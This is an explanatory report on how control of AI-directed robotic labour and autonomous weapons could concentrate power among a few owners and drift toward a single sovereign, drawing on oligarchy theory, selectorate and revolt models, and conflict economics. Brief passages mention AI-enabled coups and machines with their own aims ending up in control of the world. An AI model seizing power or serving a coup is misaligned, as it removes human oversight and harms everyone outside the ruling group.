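# Concentration of power through control of robotic labour: oligarchy, mutual deterrence and the drift toward a single sovereign

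## The claim and its terms

Robotic labour is work that AI-directed machines do in place of people, including building more machines. Several writers on technology and politics argue that once such labour is cheap and capable enough, the few people who command it could hold power that no workforce, army or electorate can check. Some of these writers also expect those few people to be a danger to one another, since each would have reason to fear the rest, and think one of them might end up ruling alone.

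The argument starts from the fact that rulers and rich people have always depended on labourers and soldiers, who could refuse to work or fight. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, name four things that have given ordinary people a stake in the institutions above them: employers wanted their work, sellers wanted their custom, armies wanted recruits, and governments needed their cooperation. Automation could weaken all four. Leaders have also depended on a smaller group of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and loyal AI systems could replace that group too.

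Set out in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Robots replace workers and soldiers, so that production and fighting no longer need large numbers of people.
2. Power passes to those who command the robots.
3. No authority stands above these commanders that could disarm or punish them.
4. Each of them gains by removing the others.
5. A lead in military AI lets one of them finish the process.

Each step can fail even if the earlier steps hold. Robots might still need so many human technicians, pilots and miners that a strike would be effective. Millions of people, or an elected body, might control the robots. A state might keep enough force to tax and police the owners, however rich they became. Owners who all had armies might find peace more profitable than war, depending partly on how large an advantage in winnings a small advantage in fighting effort would bring. A lead over rivals might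 be too brief or too small to use.

The outcome depends on where the progression toward a single sovereign stops. If the state keeps control over the owners of the robots, society becomes very unequal but still has laws. If the owners form armed camps that deter one another, nobody rules alone, but people outside the camps still lose their bargaining power.

### Owners and a single sovereign

In this argument, an owner is a person or small group with effective command of a large robotic workforce or of a force of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. An owner could be a company head, a head of government or a military commander. Legal title matters less than whose orders the machines follow. A shareholder with a claim on a million robots but no access to their controls is not an owner, while a general who can direct them is. An AI-enabled coup,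 in which a small group uses AI to seize a state, would be one way to become an owner.

Oligarchy is rule by a few people whose power rests on wealth they can defend. Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist who supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, uses the word more strictly than is necessary for the argument about robots. In an interview, FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), he classes dictators and warlords as elites and reserves "oligarch" for people empowered by wealth, though one person can be both. Robots would blur this distinction, because a robotic workforce that can build weapons is both wealth and a source of military power, and its owner could turn wealth into force without having to buy soldiers' loyalty.

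The chain ends in a single sovereign, one actor that no other can resist. At world level, this is a case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

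Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers much more than a dictator with robots. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a universal, self-enforcing moral code. He thought a good singleton could be useful, for example by ending arms races, but that a bad one would be dangerous because the fate of a whole civilisation would depend on it. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

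A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to carry an owner to that position. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Whether a lead in AI is decisive therefore depends on what rivals can still do in response, not just on the size of the lead.

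### From civil to warring to sultanistic oligarchy

Winters's *Oligarchy* (2011) treats oligarchy as the politics of wealth defence and sorts its forms by how the very rich protect their wealth. A review in La Vie des idées lays the scheme out as a two-by-two grid, based on whether oligarchs can use violence themselves and whether collective institutions or fragmented, personal rule shape the political system.

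| Type | Who holds the weapons | What protects an oligarch's property | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch, in a separate domain | The oligarch's own force | Medieval barons; warlords in early twentieth-century China |
| Ruling | The oligarchs as a group, often with each partly disarmed | A pact or shared institutions | The Roman senate; the American Mafia's Commission |
| Sultanistic | One oligarch, with the rest disarmed or outmatched | That oligarch's personal protection | Indonesia under Suharto; the Philippines under Marcos |
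| Civil | An impersonal state | Law | The United States; Singapore |

*Civil Oligarchies* (Winters, 2011) describes a civil oligarchy as one in which every oligarch has given up arms and is subject to the law rather than in control of it. The oligarchs accepted this in exchange for secure property rights. The bargain took centuries, and Winters considers it the most important transformation in the history of oligarchy.

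According to the robot argument, the bargain would break down. Owners would acquire force that the state cannot match, and the country (or the world) would slide from civil into warring oligarchy. One owner would then defeat the rest or intimidate them into submission, making the oligarchy sultanistic. Owners could avoid this by ruling collectively, in a ruling oligarchy, but they would either fail to form one or abandon it.

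Winters's history gives some support to both moves. In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), he observes that wealthy people re-arm or hire militias whenever a modern state fails to protect property. In *Ruling Oligarchies* (2011), he counts attacks by other oligarchs among the greatest dangers oligarchs have faced since the earliest stratified societies. Rome is an example of the later part of the path. The Republic carefully regulated armed force so that no oligarch could rule alone, and the system broke down when men such as Julius Caesar gained private command of large parts of the legions. According to The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* (2020), pacts between armed oligarchs generally have a poor record, although some lasted where the members were less directly involved in the violence.

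Winters's typology fits the case of robots only loosely. In the modern cases he has in mind, the state fails first and the rich arm themselves afterwards. With robots the order could reverse. A working state might lose its superiority because private machines had outgrown its own, or a head of government might turn the state's machines into a personal force. Collapsed states are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen. Winters also has no theory of when one type gives way to another, as the review in La Vie des idées points out, so his typology can describe such a change but can't show that it will happen.

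The remaining difference concerns motive. The same reviewer complains that Winters assumes without proof that his warrior-rulers sought power to defend their wealth, when they may have sought wealth to stay in power and alive. The second motive is the important one for the robot argument, because an owner who already has everything money can buy may still want more machines than the neighbour has.

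Even the word "sultanistic" may be too mild for a single sovereign who controls robotic labour. A sultanistic ruler protects the fortunes of the other oligarchs and depends on them. *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011) recounts that Suharto's wealthy supporters deserted him once his children's looting threatened their security, and he fell from power. A sovereign whose machines did the work and the fighting would have much less to fear from such a desertion.

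### How the idea developed

Bostrom's 2005 note already contains the last step. He thought a singleton could plausibly result if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), because it could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. The agency might be a state, an elite group or an individual. He wrote that the holder of such a lead could harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources, and suggested that a singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. The note does not discuss workers and soldiers losing their leverage over the powerful.

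Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, gave that account in a 2014 Quartz essay, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. He writes that mounted warrior-nobles who had trained all their lives ruled the medieval battlefield until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice could shoot one off his horse. From then on, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and Smith calls the centuries that followed the age of People Power. They produced tyrannies as well as free countries, but he argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. He predicts that rulers will no longer need that support once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale.

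Smith connects this to the economic worry about automation. If robots take most of the jobs, the last resort is to tax the rich and pay everyone else, but owners with drone armies can refuse. He likens the result to countries where the government lives on oil and other natural resources instead of its people's labour. The historical premise that the gun freed people is weak, and Smith partly concedes this. He claims only that it might have been the gun, and accepts that it may have been the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship.

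By 2025 Smith considered his military forecast "utterly vindicated". His look back, *The future of war is the future of society*, quotes the analyst Michael Kofman's report that drones cause most of the daily casualties in Ukraine. This supports his prediction about the weapon but not yet his prediction about people, because humans still piloted the drones, as he notes, and the supply of skilled operators limited how many could fly at once. The actors in the later essay are also countries competing to produce drones, not the private "Robot Lords" of 2014.

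The earlier essay says almost nothing about how those lords would treat one another. Smith pictures them in walled cantonments, with robot swarms guarding the farms and mines outside, and apparently at peace with their neighbours. The futurist David Wood expects the opposite, in what he calls the Oligarch Control Problem. He grants that AI could produce more than enough for everyone, but argues that each oligarch may still legitimately fear attack or displacement by another, especially if the next advance in AI would give one of them a brief advantage over the rest. He expects this to be highly unstable, with a risk of first strikes and with oligarchs putting their own safety ahead of everyone else's needs.

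Wood thinks the owners need not be bad people, because the incentives would push decent owners the same way. He thinks it is naive to hope that they would keep each other in check. This is the most direct statement of the mutual-fear version of the claim, but Wood presents it as a short list of points and does not model when fear leads to attack and when it leads to caution.

### Machine takeover, ordinary inequality and obedience

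Two related worries are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that AI systems might seize power for themselves. Both worries involve machines capable enough to overpower everyone else, but this report concerns machines that serve their owners' aims rather than their own. Smith put the contrast bluntly: "It's the Robot Lords we should be afraid of, not Skynet". Skynet is the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

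Writers do not always distinguish rule by an AI from rule by whoever controls it. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue sorts AI futures by Aristotle's categories of rule by one, by few and by many, and counts either an AI system or the organisation that controls it as the ruler. For Inoue, rule by one can resemble that of a philosopher king if alignment succeeds (if the AI's goals fit human ones) and becomes tyranny if alignment fails. According to the robot argument, however, even successful alignment can produce tyranny, because the machine may be perfectly aligned with a tyrant.

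Ordinary inequality of wealth, however large, is also distinct from the claim. Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, a review of Winters's later book *The Blind Spot*, reports that the 600 richest Romans were on average 16,000 times wealthier than ordinary people in the empire, and that the equivalent ratio for the United States in 2024 was 136,000. The American ratio is more than eight times the Roman one, yet Roman magnates came to command legions and American billionaires do not. The billionaires exert influence through lawyers, lobbyists and legislators, and so through institutions that other people staff and that voters can sometimes redirect.

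Such inequality has also fallen before. By Winters's figures in The American Interest, the real incomes of the top 0.1 per cent of American families were 20 per cent lower in 1955 than in 1915–20, after the crash of 1929, the New Deal and a world war. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The owners in the five-step chain would have such power, because the people who might reverse it would have nothing left to withhold.

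All of this assumes that the machines obey whoever controls them, even when ordered to fire on a crowd or on another owner's machines. Human soldiers can refuse such orders, and that possibility has restrained even rulers whose armies never did. If designers built robots to refuse unlawful orders, and owners could not undo the design, controlling the robots would give owners far less power. If the machines were merely unreliable, owners would fear their own arsenals as well as their rivals', which could make attack less tempting but accidents more likely. If the machines had aims of their own, they might end up in control of the world after one owner had defeated the rest.

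Robots also obey whoever controls them rather than a particular person. Stead and Hobbs list hacking, loyalties built into a system for someone's benefit, and seizure by force or coercion among the ways access to AI capabilities could shift instantly. This gives owners another reason to fear one another, since a rival who captured the means of giving orders would gain the whole robot force without having to defeat it.

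## How robots free their owners from needing workers and soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI spreads, attributes much of what citizens have won from their rulers to the rulers' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments paid for schools because they wanted productive workers, and extended political rights to motivate mass armies. Even tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced. The paper suggests that these needs may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. They affect dictators too, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

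If a government does enough harm to the families and home towns of its soldiers and police, they may go beyond refusing orders and overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does. Obedient machines don't pose this risk because they have no families or home towns to protect.

Two theories of politics put this dependence into formal models, which makes it easier to see exactly what robots would change.

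### The price of a ruler's supporters

The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out selectorate theory in 2003, assuming that leaders want above all to stay in office. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) restates the theory and adds the threat of revolution. In the model, a society has N residents. The selectorate is the S residents who have a real say in choosing leaders and a chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the W members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A dictator's coalition might be a few hundred officers and officials, while the democracy in the model has a coalition of half the population.

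The leader spends revenue on public goods, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, which go only to the coalition. Each private reward has to be paid to all W coalition members, so leaders with large coalitions switch to public goods and leaders with small ones hand out favours. Small coalitions also cost less to keep loyal. A rival can promise members more than they get now, but once in office he will choose his own coalition, and a defector's chance of being in it is only W/S, where S is the number of people eligible to join.

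A simplified example shows how much a ruler gains when the coalition is a smaller share of the selectorate. The example leaves out public goods, sets the value of a reward at its square root (as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do), and counts each year half as much as the one before. A challenger can offer the coalition the whole budget for one year. If the coalition is half the selectorate, the ruler must pay its members 44 per cent of the budget to keep their support. If it is a tenth of the selectorate, 28 per cent is enough, and the ruler keeps the rest.

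Robots would first change where a government's revenue comes from. In the model, revenue is R + tN·f(g), where t is the tax rate, N is the number of residents, and f(g) is what each resident produces given the level of public goods, g. R stands for "free resources", such as oil income and foreign aid, which a government can collect without a healthy, informed or willing workforce. Output from a ruler's own robots would belong in R. Public goods would then cost the ruler more, because they would no longer bring in extra tax. Suppose a health service costs 100 and makes people productive enough to bring in another 70 in tax, so its net cost to the ruler is 30. Once robots do the work, the extra tax disappears and the net cost rises to 100.

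Robots that replaced soldiers, police and officials would also reduce W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that rulers already want smaller coalitions, but that members usually resist because nobody knows who will be cut. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who called Iraq's leading officials together in July 1979, days after becoming president, and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters. Armed guards removed those who would not leave, while the officials who stayed cheered. Of the 68, 22 were later executed. Saddam still needed guards who would obey him, but an owner with robot guards would not have to worry about human guards refusing orders.

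A small staff is cheap, however, only if its members are easy to replace. Suppose that only a dozen engineers can keep a robot army running, and that any rival would need the same dozen. The coalition and the selectorate are then the same twelve people, so W/S equals one. A defector is certain of a place in the next coalition, so in the simplified example the ruler has to pay out the entire budget to keep their loyalty.

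In the theory, a ruler facing a credible revolt can either provide more public goods, to make people content, or provide fewer, because public goods such as free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly help people to organise. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, revolt is a credible threat when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members, and the ruler does better by cutting public goods if the coalition has fewer than 494. Free resources make cutting more attractive, but they also make people keener to revolt, because a new government would have more wealth to share out. A robot army, which the model leaves out, would give the ruler another option, since it could lower a revolt's chances whatever people were free to say or read.

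Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this part of the theory on data about real governments. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with plentiful free resources tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without free resources tended to increase public goods and democratise. The broader evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical technique in the 2003 book biased its results by omitting relevant variables. Their criticism weakens the findings on free resources less than it weakens the book's claim that the size of the winning coalition explains most of what people credit to democracy.

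Oil states are the nearest existing case to a robot economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them to show that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can become more independent of them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite instead. Oil states still have to pay for the army's loyalty, which robots could make unnecessary, so their experience probably understates how independent a robot owner could become.

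### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them because they feared revolution, and a promise of redistribution without the vote would not have been believed. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent by 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person receiving all the income) fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

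The model has a rich minority and a poor majority. In most years a revolt is hopeless, but with probability q the poor get a year in which it would succeed. A revolt destroys part of the economy, and the poor share the surviving fraction, µ, from then on. The rich can prevent a revolt by paying the poor, but they will stop paying when the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote is a more credible promise because the model assumes that nobody can take it back.

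Suppose a country of 100 people has a total income of 100 a year, and its 90 poor people earn 30 between them, or 0.33 each. If half the economy would survive a revolt (µ = 0.5), the poor would share 50 and get 0.56 each, so they would be better off revolting than doing nothing. In general, without concessions, the poor gain from revolt whenever µ is greater than their current share of income.

Now suppose that taxes can take at most half of all income, because people would hide their capital if the rate were higher. If the poor had the vote, they would set that rate, and each poor person would end up with 0.67, which is better than revolt. If people value each year at 0.9 of the year before, temporary payments can buy off the poor only when q is above about 0.63. Below that, the rich have to give them the vote.

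Frequent threats of revolt make democracy less likely, because if the poor could revolt in most years, they can count on being paid in most years. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state.

An army of robots would lower µ, q or both. If µ fell to 0.25 in the example, a revolt would leave each poor person with 0.28, less than the 0.33 they have now, so the rich would not have to offer anything. If robots instead made good years for revolt rare, cutting q from 0.8 to 0.2, the rich would have to give the poor the vote at the next credible threat, whereas payments would have been enough before. If q fell to zero, there would be no further threats. A robot army that could usually, but not always, put down a revolt might therefore lead to more democracy than no robot army.

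Robot workers have the opposite effect to robot soldiers. If automation reduced the poor's share of income from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the poor would gain from revolt at any µ above 0.05. People without wages also have less to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that revolution is a greater threat when its opportunity cost is low, as in a recession, and permanent mass unemployment would keep that cost low. Firms staffed by robots might also be more valuable to seize than the firms they replaced. The 2000 paper notes that human skills are harder to expropriate than other assets, whereas a captured robot factory could keep working for its new owners.

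The order of automation therefore matters a lot. If owners automated the factories long before the police, there would be a period in which most people had a strong reason to revolt and human officers still decided whether to stop them. The argument that robots lead to oligarchy holds only if robot soldiers arrive with the robot workers or before them.

Existing democracies would be at risk too, because the vote can be taken away. The 2001 paper drops the assumption that the vote is permanent. In its model, the rich can mount coups to stop democracy from redistributing their wealth. A coup normally needs willing soldiers, but owners with autonomous weapons could mount one without them.

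Some historical evidence supports the theory that the threat of revolution leads rulers to accept democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Aidt and Franck (2025) review the research in *Democratization and the threat of revolution* and find support in many studies of suffrage reform, but mixed evidence from stock markets. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the theory treats the poor as a single group, when a ruler could buy off some of them and exclude the rest.

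Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed. The elite's values may have changed, the middle class may have pushed for reform, or rival factions within the elite may have wanted new voters on their side. To the extent that these explanations are right, robots would do less damage to democracy than the model implies. For example, people who support votes for all on principle would still do so if robots replaced the police.

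### Carvalho's palace households

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) asks how much of the argument about revolt would still hold if elites no longer needed anyone's labour. He says he is describing a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome, and that happier outcomes are possible.

He begins by contrasting AI with earlier machines, which mostly took over physical tasks while workers moved into jobs that relied more on their minds. AI takes over mental tasks, so there may be no better job to move to. Once AI and humanoid robots can do both kinds of work, people with capital no longer need employees, skilled or unskilled. They then have no material interest in paying for schools and hospitals or in staying on good terms with workers, and strikes or riots do little to disrupt production.

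Protest also becomes harder. Carvalho cites research on China by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments reacted to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped suppress it. He also expects AI to pacify people by giving them virtual worlds more attractive than the real one.

In the last step, the rich leave the market. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and uses the profits to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks, cleaners and gardeners. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make robots instead, and have them do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would then need no employees or customers. It would also stop paying corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes, because it would no longer buy or sell anything. GDP would fall even if the family lived better than before.

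Carvalho calls such self-sufficient estates "palace households" and thinks feudal estates might look humane by comparison. A medieval lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food. He needed peasants, a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to them. The owner of a palace household would not depend on such workers or have those obligations.

Carvalho therefore sees no reason for elites to pay for a universal basic income. The welfare states of the twentieth century arose when workers were indispensable. He doubts that moral commitment would replace that need, because rich people who rarely dealt with poorer people would feel less in common with them.

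The motives in this chain are plausible, but the argument relies heavily on machines that Carvalho mostly takes for granted. He lists the automation of cognitive, "not physical", tasks as a distinctive feature of AI, but a palace household needs robots that can do physical work, such as picking cotton, repairing a roof and mending one another. An owner whose AI could do all the paperwork would still need to hire people if the robots could not fix the plumbing.

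Carvalho's argument is also weaker if the technology becomes cheap. He says the break between classes doesn't depend on a few companies controlling AI, and that is true of the demand for labour, which would collapse either way. But if anyone could run a human-level AI and buy a robot, ordinary families with some land could leave the market too. The rich would then owe their advantage to owning most of the land, energy and raw materials, a more familiar kind of inequality that governments have sometimes reduced.

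### Saint-Paul's owners, who still need customers

Many people are reassured by the argument that robot owners would make sure everyone else had money, because companies would have no sales if nobody earned a wage. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses a model to test whether owners would do this.

Everyone in the model buys one unit of each good in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Any good can be made by an old method that needs only raw labour, or by a modern method that needs less raw labour per unit but also a fixed number of skilled staff. Each modern method belongs to one oligarch. Competition from the old method keeps the price of every good the same, so an oligarch makes money by selling to enough people to cover the cost of the skilled staff.

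AI then replaces the skilled staff. An oligarch's costs fall, but the middle class loses its salaries and disappears, leaving everyone with only the income from raw labour. Makers of necessities gain because people can still afford their products, while makers of luxuries lose their market.

The oligarchs control the government and can save consumer society in two ways. They can allow AI and tax their own profits to pay for a basic income, or they can restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs, an option Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism.

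To illustrate the conflict between oligarchs, suppose that raw labour earns each person 100, every good sells for 10, and each good costs 5 to make by the modern method with AI. All amounts below are per person.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person can buy | After-tax profit on each good sold | Total after-tax profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 50 |
| One third | 20 | 12 | 3.3 | 40 |
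| One half | 33 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Two thirds | 50 | 15 | 1.7 | 25 |

Each maker wants to pay only enough tax for people to be able to afford his own product. The maker of the eighth good on the list wants no tax, since everyone buys it anyway. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing without a tax and wants one of exactly a third, and the maker of the fifteenth wants two thirds.

If a single oligarch who makes luxuries decides whether to allow AI, and the state can collect enough tax, he will allow it and set a basic income just high enough for people to buy from him. In a version of the model with only two skill levels, Saint-Paul proves that this is better for the oligarch than restricting AI. With many skill levels the proof is incomplete, although Saint-Paul searched many numerical cases and found no exception. If the state can't collect enough tax, the oligarch may prefer to restrict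 AI. With a maximum tax of a fifth, for instance, people in the example could afford only 11 goods under AI, and the maker of the twelfth would go out of business.

The result is much worse for everyone else if policy goes to the highest bidder. Oligarchs then offer money to a selfish policymaker, who takes the highest total offer, so the winning policy is the one that maximizes the oligarchs' combined profits. That policy is a tax of zero, as the last column shows. Makers of necessities outbid makers of luxuries, AI goes ahead, and there is no basic income and no middle class. Only necessities are still mass-produced. Even the makers of necessities would pay to block AI if they expected it to bring high taxes through public pressure.

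So the need for customers protects people less than it seems to. Owners who sell food don't need rich customers, and they outbid the owners who do. Saint-Paul finds one exception. If oligarchs care enough about staying in business for its own sake, the makers of luxuries will pay more to stop AI and can win.

Saint-Paul's model isn't about robots, though, and its result isn't a forecast for a fully automated economy. People in the model still earn wages for raw labour, and the market depends on those wages. If raw labour earned nothing, the model implies that people could buy nothing, profits would be zero and there would be nothing to tax for a basic income. The oligarchs also have no weapons, and they compete by bribing the state that enforces their monopolies.

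Saint-Paul and Carvalho disagree about whether oligarchs would need customers. In Saint-Paul's model an oligarch without customers is ruined, while in Carvalho's scenario his robots make what he wants directly. Saint-Paul describes today's rich better, since most large fortunes are shares in companies that sell things to the public, and would be worth little if the public stopped buying. Carvalho's scenario applies once an owner can use factories to supply himself. Owners might move from Saint-Paul's situation to Carvalho's, and could then end a basic income they had funded in order to have customers.

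### Suppliers, technicians and the law

The obvious objection is that nobody is close to owning a self-sufficient robot workforce. Computer chips are the clearest obstacle. According to Carvalho, in January 2025 TSMC in Taiwan made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and Samsung made the rest. Only ASML in the Netherlands made the machines that print them. His palace household could grow its own cotton but could not make its robots' processors. AI also needs data centres, which need large amounts of electricity.

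Weapons also depend on people, as Ukraine's reliance on a limited supply of skilled drone pilots showed. For this argument, the number of machines matters less than how many people must fly, repair, supply and build them, and whether those people could all refuse at once.

Owners also depend on the law, because courts and officials uphold a company's control over its factories, patents and suppliers. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people write, interpret and enforce laws, with some discretion at each stage. An owner who defied the state could lose his licences, bank accounts and contracts long before the state used force. The same paper warns that this protection could weaken. AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If they came to draft statutes and decide cases, the law could become too complicated for most people to use, even if no laws were repealed.

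The usual reply is that these kinds of dependence shrink gradually, and that owners can stop needing most people before every kind of dependence ends. Carvalho describes the process as step-by-step adaptation, not a conspiracy. A company automates its warehouses, then its accounts, then some of its repairs, without ever announcing that it no longer needs the public. If robots eventually build robots, the number of people needed could fall quickly late in the process.

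This reply has some merit, because a boycott by suppliers is much weaker than a strike. A strike stops production the same day, but an owner's existing robots keep working after a chip-maker refuses to sell. If a tenth of the remaining robots wore out each year without being replaced, more than half would still be running after six years. That would give the owner plenty of time to find another supplier or threaten the current one.

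But gradual automation doesn't reduce everyone's leverage at the same rate. The last few technicians, like the dozen engineers, could become more powerful, because each would be harder to replace and they could act together more easily than a million factory workers. The loss of skills that Carvalho predicts might add to their power for a while. He notes that DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in programming competitions to beating 85 per cent of them, and expects results like that to put students off learning to code. He thinks this would speed up automation, and in the long run it might. Until then, fewer people would know how to repair the systems that owners rely on, and those people could ask for a great deal.

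Owners would therefore probably stop needing the public well before they became completely independent. An owner might have no use for a hundred million workers and still need a few thousand specialists and a chip factory on another continent. Few voters would be among those specialists, so the owner's bargain with the electorate would break, but the owner still could not ignore whoever controlled the factory.

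Carvalho mentions in passing that the new elite might form a club whose members trade critical resources only with one another. They would no longer need workers or soldiers but would still depend on one another, and each would command machines that could take by force what the others refused to sell.

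## Why rivalry between armed owners may not settle into a balance

Economists usually assume that someone enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews a branch of economics that drops this assumption, so people must choose between producing things and taking what others have produced. Robot owners with no authority above them would face the same choice, since a machine guarding a mine or attacking a neighbour isn't producing anything.

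Owners of robotic labour might arm themselves until none was worth attacking, and then leave one another alone. Or they might become more and more unequal in power until only one was left. Which happens depends heavily on how much more an owner wins by fighting slightly harder than a rival.

### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include struggles between countries, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners fighting off claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Such anarchy can be orderly and stable, but it can also break down into either a hierarchy or what he calls amorphy. In amorphy, nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them, as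 with fish feeding in the open sea.

In the model, each rival splits its resources between production and fighting. Suppose there are two owners with resources R₁ and R₂, who devote shares f₁ and f₂ of them to fighting. Their fighting efforts are then f₁R₁ and f₂R₂, and the contest divides the total resources between them by this rule:

(what owner 1 wins) / (what owner 2 wins) = (f₁R₁ / f₂R₂)^m

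The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. An owner who makes twice the effort of a rival wins about 1.4 times as much as the rival if m is 0.5, twice as much if m is 1, and four times as much if m is 2.

Whatever an owner wins is what it has to work and fight with in the next round, so today's ratio of winnings becomes tomorrow's ratio of resources. If the ratio settles down, it must be the same before and after a round:

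R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^m × (R₁/R₂)^m

Dividing both sides by (R₁/R₂)^m gives (R₁/R₂)^(1−m) = (f₁/f₂)^m, and taking the root gives the steady state:

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m))

The exponent m/(1−m) is 1 when m is 0.5, but 9 when m is 0.9. Suppose one owner devotes a 10 per cent larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival does (22 per cent instead of 20, for example). It ends up with 1.1 times the rival's resources when m is 0.5, but about 2.4 times as much when m is 0.9, because each round's winnings help it to win the next.

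If m is 1 or more, the formula no longer describes a stable balance. The table shows how far ahead the more warlike owner gets if the two start equal and never change their shares.

| Decisiveness (m) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.10 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.9 | 1.09 times | 1.42 times | 1.75 times | 2.36 times |
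| 1.0 | 1.10 times | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.15 times | 6.6 times | 11 million times | No limit |

The same arithmetic shows whether a head start lasts. Suppose one owner begins with four times the other's resources, and both devote the same share to fighting. At m = 0.5, the leader has only twice its rival's resources after one round and 1.4 times after two. At m = 0.9, it still has about 2.3 times as much after five rounds. At m = 1 the lead never shrinks, and at m = 1.5 it grows to eight times after one round and 23 times after two. The argument that an early lead in robots would be permanent therefore depends on m being at least 1, or close enough to 1 that the leader has time to defeat its rivals.

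### The cost of keeping up

The owners also choose what share of their resources to devote to fighting. Suppose each wants to maximise its long-run income, takes its rival's share as given, and can turn a unit of resources into a unit of either fighting or production.

Start from a position where the two are equal. If an owner raises its fighting share by 1 per cent, the ratio of resources eventually moves in its favour by m/(1−m) per cent. Half of that shows up as a gain in its own holdings, since the two start with half each. The cost is that less is left for production, which falls by f/(1−f) per cent. The owner stops when the gain equals the cost:

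½ × m/(1−m) = f/(1−f), which gives f = m/(2−m)

At m = 0.5 each side devotes 33 per cent of its resources to fighting, and at m = 0.9 it devotes 82 per cent. So even in a stable balance, two owners of enormous robot workforces could use most of what they have to hold each other off. Neither could stop, because whichever stopped would lose nearly everything.

These owners hold back from spending more on fighting because they care only about income. If one owner raises the share of its resources spent on fighting by 10 per cent from its equilibrium level, and its rival's share stays the same, both lose income. At m = 0.9, the aggressor ends up with 2.4 times the rival's resources, but it now spends 90 per cent of them on fighting, so its income falls by 23 per cent. The rival's income falls by 40 per cent. At m = 0.5, the aggressor loses only about half a per cent of its income and the rival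 about 5 per cent.

An owner who wanted to be safe, or to be first, might willingly accept those losses. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) gives one reason to expect such owners. It studies which preferences would survive natural selection in small groups of rivals, such as neighbouring countries. Those preferences lead the rivals to reject some peaceful divisions of resources that players in the standard equilibrium would accept. In a small group, harming a rival improves one's own relative position, an advantage that an owner who counts only income would ignore. Robot owners wouldn't have evolved as a separate species, but if several rounds of fighting had removed the less aggressive ones, the survivors could be unusually combative.

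Hirshleifer's paradox of power works in the other direction. A poor rival often has more to gain from fighting than from producing, so it fights harder in proportion to its means and can catch up with a richer one. That would help keep a group of owners in balance. But *Continuing Conflict*, which models two groups fighting continuously over renewable natural resources, finds that the paradox corrects itself over time, so a weaker owner can't count on it for lasting protection.

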